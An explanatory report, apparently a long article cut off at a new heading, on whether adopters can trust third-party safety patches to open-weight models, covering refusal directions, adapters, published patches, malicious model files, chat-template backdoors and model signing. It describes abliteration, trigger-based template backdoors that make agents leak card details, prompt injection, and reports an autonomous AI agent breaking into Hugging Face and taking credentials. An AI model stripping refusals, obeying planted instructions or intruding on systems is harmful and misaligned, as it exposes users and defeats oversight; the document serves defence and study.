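# Trusting third-party safety patches to open-weight models

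## What a safety patch is and how it reaches its users

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples include DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and NVIDIA's Nemotron. People who change such a model often publish the result, and some describe it as safer than the developer's release. Their version may, for instance, refuse more requests for help with crimes or ignore malicious instructions hidden in a document. Such a change is a safety patch, and the third party that makes and distributes it is the publisher. The developer's release is the original model, and the person or organisation deciding whether to use the patched model is the adopter.

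An adopter downloads billions of weights and a description of them, and nobody can tell by reading the weights whether the description is true. To check, the adopter has to test the model, compare it with the original, or find out how the publisher made it. How much each method can prove depends on what the patch changes.

### Weights, activations and refusals

The parameters of a model are also called its weights. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Most weights are stored in large tables called weight matrices. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by its matrices and adds the result to a running total. The intermediate lists are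 called activations. They change with the prompt, but the weights don't. The model uses the last activations to compute how likely each possible next token is.

A developer sets a model's weights by training it, usually first on a large amount of text and then on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with their answers, and often weakens the model's tendency to refuse such harmful requests. The usual training objective rewards predicting the new answers well but doesn't reward preserving refusals, so the weights that refusals depend on can change.

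*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reviews research on how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. Refusals seem to depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, so a modest change in how answers begin can undo them. Small changes to the weights can move a model out of the region where it behaves safely. Even harmless training data can raise compliance with harmful requests, so a fine-tuner can weaken a model's safety without intending to. The size of the loss varies a good deal between public fine-tunes.

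Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to it, which is the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full correction contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they contain about 131,000 numbers, but the correction can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions. A small file called an adapter stores these pairs for many matrices, and the user's software adds it to the model.

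In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for professional fields such as medicine and law on seven base models to measure what can go wrong when people download adapters made by others. The attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants) was 69.8% when the training data came only from the field, and 1.4% when it also included safety examples. The base models had never learned to refuse, so the high rate reflects protection that was missing from the start, not protection that fine-tuning removed. In either case, the person who downloads the adapter faces the same risk and gets no sign of it.

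Refusal also corresponds to a fairly simple pattern in a model's activations. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Researchers average the activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is called the refusal direction, and how far an activation lies along it largely separates refusing from complying. Treating refusal as a single fixed direction is an approximation, since Han and Takahashi cite work that finds several such directions in one model and other work in which fine-tuning makes the direction drift.

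Much of the research on this direction has been about erasing it. In an experiment by Arditi and colleagues, cited by Han and Takahashi, deleting the direction from the weights of Qwen chat models let up to about 80% of harmful requests through. Hobbyists call the technique "abliteration". Michigan Public counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, up from about 600 in 2024. Most of the refusal edits people share therefore make models refuse less, and a publisher of safety patches uses much the same tools to make them refuse more.

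### Why outsiders publish safer versions

People make safety patches either to repair damage from fine-tuning or because the original model may not be very safe to begin with. DeepSeek-R1, an example of the second, drew the most patches. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, found that the model responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, and attributed this to a lack of extensive safety training. It also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models. The developers' own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's inherent safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and as superior with a separate risk control system. Someone who runs the weights alone has to supply that system. The developers also warn that further fine-tuning could compromise the model's existing protections.

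Patches appeared soon after R1's release in January 2025. On 31 January, the security vendor Enkrypt AI (2025) announced a safety-trained version of a small R1 model and reported a 47% reduction in overall risk by its own measure.

### The forms a patch takes

The crudest form of safety patch is a whole new checkpoint, a complete saved set of the model's weights. The publisher fine-tunes the original model and uploads all the weights, which take up more than a terabyte for the full DeepSeek-R1, with its 671 billion parameters. The adopter loads the checkpoint like any other model. The files don't record which weights the publisher changed, by how much, or why.

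An adapter is far smaller and keeps the change separate from the original model. *ALICE adapters*, published on Hugging Face by the account memo-ozdincer, contains six, each for a different Llama or Qwen model. They defend against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. A few lines of Python fetch Llama-3.3-70B from Meta's repository and its adapter from the publisher's. On AgentDojo, a test of agents under such attacks, the adapter cut attack success from 14.04% to 0.31%. With no attack under way, the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 59.9% to 53.6%. An adopter can see exactly which matrices the file changes, but not how the change will affect the model in every situation.

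*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The patch is a learned prefix of 50 "virtual tokens", which are lists of numbers that the software places before every prompt and that need not match any real word. On Llama-2-7B, the prefix contains about 205,000 numbers (50 lists of 4,096), which adds 0.003% to the model's nearly seven billion parameters. A comparable LoRA adapter is some 200 times larger.

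The prefix is trained in two stages while the model stays frozen. The first stage trains the prefix to make the model reproduce the answers of a safer reference model. The second uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the reference model's answer marked as better and the unpatched model's as worse. Imitation alone gave fluent text but little extra safety, while preference training alone improved safety but degraded the text. Combining them came close to the reference models on toxicity and gender bias, with similar fluency. Since the method needs only the reference model's answers, an outsider can make such a patch without access to that model's weights. The protection lasts only as long as the serving software applies the prefix.

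The last form is a direct weight edit, in which the publisher computes a change from a formula and adds it to chosen matrices without a training run. The publisher can distribute the edit separately as an adapter or save it into a full checkpoint, which then looks from the outside like any other new checkpoint.

Arazzi and colleagues built a neural network that converts an unsafe adapter into a safer one, and it lowered average attack success from about 70% to about 13%. They intend it to be distributed as a download, like the adapters it repairs, so an adopter who uses it to avoid trusting an adapter's unknown publisher has to trust the tool's unknown publisher instead. They also don't claim that it protects against a publisher who has access to the tool when designing an adapter.

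### The Safety Direction Adapter in full

Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, published a patch simple enough to follow from start to finish. It is used a little differently from the R1 patches. It takes a direction from a developer's own instruction-tuned release, such as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to strengthen the many fine-tunes other people have made in the same family.

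They first extract a direction, v, from the original model. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record its activation at the last token before the answer begins, which gives one list of numbers per prompt. They then average each group, subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean, and scale the result to length one to get v. For their headline results, they do this separately for every layer, with roughly 4,000 prompts in one group and 2,000 in the other. The model doesn't have to write any answers, and for the small models the process takes one or two minutes on a single older graphics card.

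The second step turns v into a change of weights:

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

W is a matrix that writes into the model's running total, and the number λ sets the strength of the patch. For an input x, W alone produces the output y = Wx, and the patch adds λ v (vᵀy) to it. Since vᵀy is the amount of y that lies along v, the patch multiplies that component by 1 + λ and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. In two dimensions, with v pointing along the first axis and λ = 0.2, an output of (3, 4) becomes (3.6, 4).

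The patch amplifies whatever signal the matrix already writes along the harmful-minus-harmless axis, in either direction, rather than adding a constant push towards refusal. This would explain why it can help a fine-tune in which the signal has grown faint, and why it can misfire on a harmless prompt that registers as slightly harmful. With λ = −1, the same formula removes the component entirely, which is abliteration. Han and Takahashi use 0.2 for models of one to two billion parameters and 0.4 for larger ones. In one of their cruder variants, a strength of 1 made the Qwen model's output collapse, so they halved the strength.

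The update has rank one because it is a single column, v, times a single row, vᵀW. Every column of ΔW is therefore a multiple of v, so the correction can move the matrix's output only along v. An adopter can check that a patch meets this restriction. A rank-one update also fits the LoRA format exactly, with B = √λ v and A = √λ (vᵀW).

The adapter is an ordinary file for PEFT, a widely used software library for small additions to models. The library adds BA to the matching matrices when the model loads, and an operator who dislikes the result can remove the file to restore the previous weights without retraining. One adapter serves a whole family of models, but its stored A is fixed. If A comes from the original model's matrices, the amplification is exact on the original but only approximate on a fine-tune whose matrices have changed.

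Han and Takahashi tested the patch on 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, grouped into four categories. Safety measures refusal of harmful requests, and Cyber measures refusal to help with hacking. Excess measures acceptance of harmless requests that look suspicious, and General measures knowledge and reasoning. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The table gives the averages before and after patching, with the number of models in brackets.

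| Family | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Mean of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 | 36.1 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 | 43.3 → 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 | 46.7 → 47.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 | 50.8 → 50.5 |

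After patching, the small Llama models have a safety score above the original's 55.8, a good result for a patch that takes two minutes of computing. But the patch also makes models refuse more harmless requests, and this effect grows with model size. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, the extra refusals cancel the gains.

The averages also hide the fact that three of the eight small Llama fine-tunes got worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. A version with one direction for all layers, at full strength, raised the small Qwen models' Cyber score by 26.8 points and lowered their Excess score by 21.8. The choice of prompts matters a great deal too. Replacing only the harmless prompts with everyday instructions turned a loss of 1.8 points in one of the three Llama fine-tunes into a gain of 0.5. An adopter therefore needs the prompt lists as well as the formula to understand the patch.

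These gains are best read as showing the direction of change, not its size. Three language models graded the answers by majority vote, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of the items, and with a single grader the measured safety effect could change sign. The test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to derive v, and Han and Takahashi did not test attackers who adapt their prompts to the patched model. They acknowledge these limits and also warn that anyone who holds the adapter can reverse its sign and use it to weaken refusals. They therefore plan to release the adapters in stages, after a misuse review.

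### Published patches and what their makers disclosed

Few releases come with that much detail. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, a full checkpoint of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 from April 2025, is among the best-known releases. The model card (the description page that accompanies a model) lists 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public dataset, and about 350,000 multilingual examples that Microsoft developed internally. The model's entry in Microsoft's Azure catalogue adds that DeepSeek-R1 itself wrote the answers used for training. The card evaluates harm with 320 queries from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and reports that *MAI-DS-R1* produced less harmful content than the original.

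According to the card, the original model's earlier limitations remain, including its security considerations. The card's summary also contains an error that could confuse adopters. It says the model blocks 99.3% of the test prompts on sensitive topics, but the rest of the page makes clear that the model answers them. In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) added a data summary that repeats the two figures and confirms the use of AI-generated data. The data summary answers only "Yes" to the question of whether the data was cleaned or modified before training.

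Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) disclosed much more in *RealSafe-R1*. They patched five smaller R1 models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and published the weights. They had DeepSeek-R1 generate reasoning and refusals for 15,000 harmful prompts, including 5,000 jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request), then fine-tuned the smaller models on the results. The paper names the two public datasets the prompts came from and includes the instruction given to R1 and the main training settings. Under one automated jailbreak method, the 32-billion-parameter model's average harmfulness fell from 0.73 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

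Their results table also shows that on 250 safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, the original 7-billion-parameter model complied fully with 90.0% and the patched one with 9.6%. The text describes the general effect as "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs" and illustrates it with the 8-billion-parameter model, where compliance fell from 90.8% to 56.8%. Neither drop is slight, and an adopter who read only the text would underestimate the one for the 7-billion model.

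A patch's name doesn't reliably show what it contains. Two unrelated patches of the same original model are both called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. One comes from the telecoms company China Unicom. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning all the weights of the R1 models on about 50,000 examples raised the refusal rate on a Chinese-language safety test by 18.39%.

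The other, from September 2025, comes from Huawei and Zhejiang University. The Standard's *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring* reports that DeepSeek had no apparent part in it. By Huawei's figures, the model was nearly 100% successful against common harmful content, and Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, puts the number of threat types at 14. When testers disguised the requests through role play or encoding, success dropped to 40%. The repository for Zhejiang University and Huawei's *DeepSeek-R1-Safe* outlines the training in four short steps and links to the weights, but it lists at least eight of Huawei's Atlas servers as the minimum for running them, so few adopters could repeat the tests.

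These releases also define "safe" differently. Huawei counts politically sensitive content among the harms its model should block. Microsoft trained its version to discuss topics that the original had refused, and says this was partly to reduce "CCP-aligned restrictions". Both companies started from DeepSeek-R1 but moved it in opposite directions on the same questions. An adopter therefore has to find out what a publisher intended to change before judging whether the patch worked.

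In 2026, commercial publishers turned to NVIDIA's Nemotron. Sugue (2026) reports in *Alice helps train NVIDIA Nemotron models for safety* that the vendor Alice worked with Inflection AI to reduce flattery and unhealthy attachment in personal assistants, and with AI21 to defend against indirect prompt injection. The training data came from Alice's database of real threats. Alice says resistance to injection rose by 41 points.

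Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes similar training in four of the risk areas that NVIDIA and Microsoft had set out in guidance that October. Some of the risks had no public test, so Scale AI wrote new ones, according to its *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026). Each new test pairs a request the model should decline with a similar one it should fulfil. This is good practice, and would have revealed the over-refusal in the 7-billion-parameter RealSafe model immediately. But Scale AI wrote the tests, trained the model and reported the score, so an adopter would want somebody else to run the tests.

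*Qwen3-8B-hardened* (2026), at the far end of the range, is the output of an automated tool that scans a model, fine-tunes it, scans it again and uploads the result. The model is called "hardened" even though its scorecard lists no vulnerabilities before or after fine-tuning, a reduction of 0.0% and the status "needs work".

### How a release can fail its adopter

Most of the shortcomings so far are ones that an honest publisher can have, and several are visible in the publisher's own figures. An adopter also has to reckon with carelessness that nobody has measured, and with publishers who mean harm. A release can fail in three ways:

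- The package can contain malicious files, which attack the adopter's computer when someone opens or loads them, whatever the weights are like.
- The model can have a weakened safeguard, meaning protection that is worse than the original's or the label's for anyone who asks, whether by accident or by design.
- The weights can carry a backdoor, behaviour that someone deliberately hid in the model and that appears only under a condition of the attacker's choosing, the trigger.

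## Malicious package files, false identities and what signatures prove

An adopter who downloads a patched model needs to know whether the files are the ones the publisher made, whether the publisher is who it seems to be, and whether the model behaves well. Cryptography can verify the files very well and the publisher's identity fairly well. It can't show whether the model behaves well, although people often assume that a signed model is safe. Attackers have already published malicious models on public sites, some under someone else's name, and they could have signed every file.

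### What each file in a release can do

Besides the weights, a release usually contains a configuration file that describes the model's architecture, a tokenizer file, a chat template and sometimes a few Python scripts.

The weight file used to be the main danger. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, saves weights by default in the pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, which can run any program on the computer that opens the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises people to load pickle files only from publishers they trust. Hugging Face also lists the code that each pickle file imports, so visitors can spot anything suspicious. It also introduced a simpler format called safetensors.

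A safetensors file contains a header that gives the name, shape and position of each weight matrix, followed by the numbers. It has no instructions to execute, so loading it can't run code. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader also rejects any file that the listed matrices don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end. But the format doesn't limit the values of the numbers, so a safetensors file can hold a model that helps with every crime or one with a backdoor in its weights.

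GGUF is a third format, popular with people who run models on their own computers. It packs the weights, tokenizer and chat template into a single file. Most GGUF files are quantised, which means they store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The programs that run these files read only the parts the header points to, so an attacker can append a whole program after the last weight matrix and the model will still load and answer as usual.

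Python scripts shipped with a model are dangerous whatever format the weights are in. Some models need code that the standard libraries don't include, so the publisher supplies it and the configuration file points to it. The library runs this code only if the user switches on `trust_remote_code`. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. Its script stole passwords and keys before the library had read any weights. An AI agent had built the model, and 14 seconds after the upload the script ran on the agent's machine and leaked the agent's keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day.

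The tokenizer file is a table that converts text into tokens and the model's output tokens back into text. The security company HiddenLayer showed in May 2026 that replacing one string in this table lets an attacker control what a model appears to write, including the commands it sends to other software. The weights stay the same, and the model may well compute the right answer before the altered table converts it into a different one. ControlPlane, a consultancy, adds that the change survives fine-tuning and that no public scanner checked for it at the time. But an adopter can easily find it by comparing the file with the original model's, since most safety patches don't need to change the tokenizer.

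### Backdoors in chat templates

A chat template is a small program, shipped with a model, that turns a conversation into the model's input text. It runs before every answer and marks which words came from the user and which from the operator. Because it is a program, it can also check what the user wrote and add text that never appears in the chat window.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how much harm an altered chat template can do. They tested 18 models from seven families, with one to 72 billion parameters, and did not change the weights. They edited fewer than ten lines of each template so that it added a hidden instruction at the top of the prompt when the user's message contained a particular ordinary phrase. Without the phrase, the altered template produced exactly the same text as the original.

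They then tested clean and altered templates, each with and without the phrase, using 500 factual questions for each combination. Accuracy averaged 90% with clean templates and no phrase, and hardly changed when only the phrase or only the altered template was present. With both, it fell to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Asked what Nikola Tesla's father wanted his son to become, one model answered "a medical doctor" when the correct answer was a priest. Another hidden instruction made models include the attacker's web address in 90% of answers on average, and no model did so without the trigger. Results were similar in the four programs Fogel and colleagues used to run the models.

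Agents can do more damage because they take actions. In one demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker in all four trials that reached the checkout, then completed the purchase normally. On the broader AgentDojo benchmark, the attack succeeded with the trigger present in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. A standard defence that marks off untrusted data made no difference, because the malicious instruction came from the template, not the data. The ALICE adapters would probably not help much either, for the same reason.

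These are true backdoors, but they are far easier to find than backdoors in the weights because a template is readable text. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing it line by line with the one in the developer's own repository, which would immediately reveal any added lines. They found only 3,130 distinct templates among about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, few enough for a small team to read them all. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the backdoored models that the researchers uploaded, and neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models, committed to a fix.

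The comparison cannot show whether a changed template is malicious, because many organisations change their templates for good reasons. Fogel and colleagues used a template to make models safer. Combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, it raised refusals of malicious requests by 12.5% on average without any refusals of harmless ones. When a safety patch changes the template, somebody therefore has to read the new lines and decide what they do. Automated scanners can look for suspicious patterns, but an attacker who expects them can disguise the trigger.

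### Incidents from PoisonGPT to the Malspark scan

The best-known early warning was *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 demonstration by Huynh and Hardouin. They changed one fact in the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin when asked who first set foot on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

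Huynh and Hardouin present this small difference as evidence that benchmarks can't catch such an edit. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a test of toxic language contains no questions about the moon. But adopters still have a real problem, because they don't know which question to ask. Their company, Mithril Security, was also about to launch a product for proving where models come from. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they announced publicly that the model was malicious.

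On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malware in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The repository copied the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own document. The main difference was an instruction to run a script after downloading. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. One of the script's functions was named as if it verified a checksum (a number for detecting changed files), but it turned off a security check and fetched the attacker's command from another website. This let the attacker replace the malware without changing the repository.

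Within 18 hours, the repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. An adopter who took popularity as a sign of safety would have trusted a malicious repository. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account that contained nearly the same script and were named after models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. These had been online since 24 April.

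On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün reports that it found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. The title of Düzgün's report nevertheless describes the downloads as victims.

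Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. Each contained a Windows program, hidden after the last matrix, that could steal passwords and watch the user's screen and webcam. The account uploaded the files with clean chat templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on 26 November, so a reviewer who read them on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with them. After the replacement, the model began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the hidden program if the user ran it. Loading the model did not start the program.

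The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted agents. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. It closely resembles the attack Fogel and colleagues had tested in the laboratory, but its trigger was much more common.

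Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says every file is scanned at each change, but Cornelißen notes that the documentation limits scanning to files under 2 GB, and many model files are larger. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but a copy of one of the malicious files was still available that day from Ollama, another distribution site.

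Five in 3.27 million is not an estimate of how many models are malicious, because Malspark looked for malicious templates and hidden data, not for bad behaviour in the weights. It also came two days after Hugging Face had removed the repositories that JFrog found. All five models advertised weaker refusals, and none was a safety patch. But like the users of a safety patch, their users had to trust an unknown person who had changed somebody else's model.

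### How hashes and signatures work

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. An adopter who has examined a model can record its hash and refuse any file whose hash doesn't match. This is called pinning. Cornelißen used a hash to identify the copy on Ollama without downloading it.

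Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a matching hash shows that the bytes haven't changed since the user pinned them, but not whether "they were ever the right bytes". A signature also links the file to a person or organisation. Only the publisher's private key, which it keeps secret, can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the publisher's public key.

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the release, including the configuration and the tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file. The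 adopter's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again from the downloaded files, and compares them with the manifest. One signature covers the whole release, so the check fails even if an attacker swaps only the chat template.

The check also fails when someone changes a signed model for honest reasons, such as quantising it. The new file needs a new signature from whoever made it. An adopter who downloads a quantised copy of a safety patch may therefore have to trust both the patch's publisher and the person who converted it.

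The adopter still has to know whose public key it is. Sigstore, a free signing service that OMS supports, ties each signature to an identity such as an email address or an automated workflow on the code-sharing site GitHub. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, from December 2026, explains that the publisher first proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The publisher then signs the files with a temporary key and throws the key away. A timestamp or an entry in a transparency log proves that the signing happened within those ten minutes. A transparency log is a public record that people can add to but can't rewrite without being detected, so a publisher can search it for signatures that somebody else made in its name.

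Chainguard also reported a serious flaw in this system on 22 November. An attacker who had stolen a single login token could keep forging valid signatures long after the certificate expired. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, but an adopter who hasn't updated the checking software remains exposed.

Signatures can cover statements about a model as well as its files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes three kinds of statement. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim reports something like a benchmark score. All three end with the words "as attested by identity A". The signature proves that A made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim is true. Consumers have to rely on A for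 that, and CoSAI tells them to decide whether they trust the signer before they check anything else.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for provenance claims in ordinary software. Its build record names the source code, the exact version and the workflow that produced a file. A bill of materials is an inventory, which for a model would list the training datasets, the original model and the software involved, according to ralphbean's post *OMS model signature and other attestations* on the signing project's issue tracker. Both would show the adopter of a safety patch what to check, but neither proves that the listed data and code produced these particular weights. Proving that would require rebuilding the weights.

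### How far model hubs have adopted signing

Adoption of OMS is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue with OMS since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, has integrated the standard. These signatures help an adopter confirm that it has the genuine original model, but they don't show that somebody else's patch to it is good.

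On Hugging Face, publishers can sign each change to a repository with their own key. According to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights*, the change gets a "Verified" badge if the signature matches a key in the author's profile. The badge protects against an intruder who has stolen only the password or token for uploading. But it links a change to an account, not to a company, and an impostor can add a key to their own profile. In June 2026, Hugging Face (2026) also began letting automated workflows publish models without a stored token, so attackers have one less secret to steal.

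The GGUF files that most people run locally have much less protection. Fogel and colleagues found that people share them without signatures, build records or any account of who has handled them.

Ordinary software has had such tools for longer, and the results aren't entirely reassuring. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) contrasts Debian, a version of Linux, with most sites for sharing code libraries. Debian accepts source code from a vetted group and builds the programs on its own machines before signing them. Most library sites accept finished files from anyone with an account, and a file uploaded with a stolen token gets the same site signature as a genuine one. Model hubs work much more like these sites than like Debian.

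A hub can also be compromised. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure and taken several credentials. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later revealed its own models were involved. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public model. If it had, a hash displayed on the same site might have changed too. A hash that the publisher also prints elsewhere, such as in a paper or on its own website, protects adopters better.

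### Does a signature make a model safe?

The argument "it is signed, so it is safe" needs four premises:

1. The files have not changed since someone signed them.
2. The signer is the party the adopter has in mind.
3. No intruder interfered with the files before the signer signed them.
4. The signer is honest and knows how the model behaves.

The table shows what three common checks would have done in each incident. One of the incidents, which Nesbitt describes, was an attack on Ultralytics, a software library for image recognition. In December 2024, intruders got into the project's own release process, and the first malicious versions came out with valid build records.

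| Incident | Pinned hash | Confirming who the publisher is | Valid signature from whoever uploaded it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonGPT | Only if the hash came from EleutherAI | Would have stopped it | No help, since an impostor can sign |
| Open-OSS/privacy-filter | No help, since the malware was on another site | Would have stopped it | No help |
| Mir2k | A hash from before 26 November would have kept out the new template, but not the hidden program | No known identity to confirm | No help |
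| timdedid | No help to someone who pinned the malicious file | No known identity to confirm | No help |
| Ultralytics | Would have protected users who stayed on an older version | No help, since it was the real project | No help against the first malicious versions |

A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since they were signed, as long as the checking software has no flaw like the one in Sigstore. None of these attacks required changing signed files, because the attackers either published the files themselves or took over the process that produced them.

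Confirming the publisher's identity would have stopped both impostors, but this check is harder to use for a safety patch. An adopter could require EleutherAI's signature on the original GPT-J, but requiring it on a patched GPT-J would rule out every honest third-party patch, because EleutherAI didn't make the patched files. The only available signature is the publisher's own, which is useful only to the extent that the adopter has other reasons to trust that publisher. An adapter reduces the problem, because the adopter can check the original model against the developer's hashes and needs to trust the publisher only for the small additional file.

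Attackers can also use a name that people already trust. In 2024, HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could take over a service on Hugging Face that converted pickle files to safetensors, and then propose changes to any repository under the service's name. The repository's owner would have seen what looked like a routine suggestion from a bot meant to make models safer.

The Ultralytics attack shows why the signer's own process matters. The build records for the first malicious versions were accurate, because the project's workflow had produced them. The records still helped investigators distinguish those versions from a later batch, which the intruders uploaded with a stolen token and which had no build records.

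The premise about honesty and knowledge is the weakest because no cryptographic check can test it. CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A signature does assure consumers that they get what the producer intended to release, but that offers little protection if the producer is timdedid. Honest publishers can also release flawed models, as with the 7-billion-parameter RealSafe model, which would pass any signature check despite its needless refusals.

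An adopter can still rule out most of the attacks in the table without trusting the publisher. In every attack except PoisonGPT, the malicious part was in a script, a template or extra data, and few safety patches need to change any of these. The adopter can take the tokenizer, configuration and template from the original developer, accept only safetensors weights from the publisher, and refuse to run any code that comes with them. These steps would not have stopped PoisonGPT, because its false answer about the moon was in the weights and would have remained even if every other file had been replaced with EleutherAI's own.

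## Safeguards that are weaker than the label says

A safeguard is weakened if it protects less well than the original model's safeguard or than its label claims. Unlike a backdoor, a weakened safeguard needs no trigger, so an ordinary test can find it if the test contains the right prompts. A patch can improve on the original and still fall short of its label. If the publisher promises that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests but it refuses only 80%, an adopter who believed the promise may have left out a filter that would have caught the requests the model doesn't refuse.

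Publishers cause such failures either on purpose or by mistake, and the mistakes are called honest regressions. The harm to the adopter is the same, because whoever sends a harmful prompt gets the same answer either way. Arazzi and colleagues treat the two alike when they describe the threat from downloaded adapters, including publishers who leave out refusals "carelessly or deliberately".

An adopter can rarely prove that a publisher weakened a model's safeguards on purpose. Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a saboteur's weights may look just like a careless publisher's. Any evidence of intent is probably in the publisher's notes and messages, not in the released files. Intent matters when the adopter decides whether to trust the publisher's other releases, or how hard to look for a backdoor in this one, but it doesn't affect whether this model's safeguards protect people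 well enough for the adopter to use it.

### How a patch can look better and be worse

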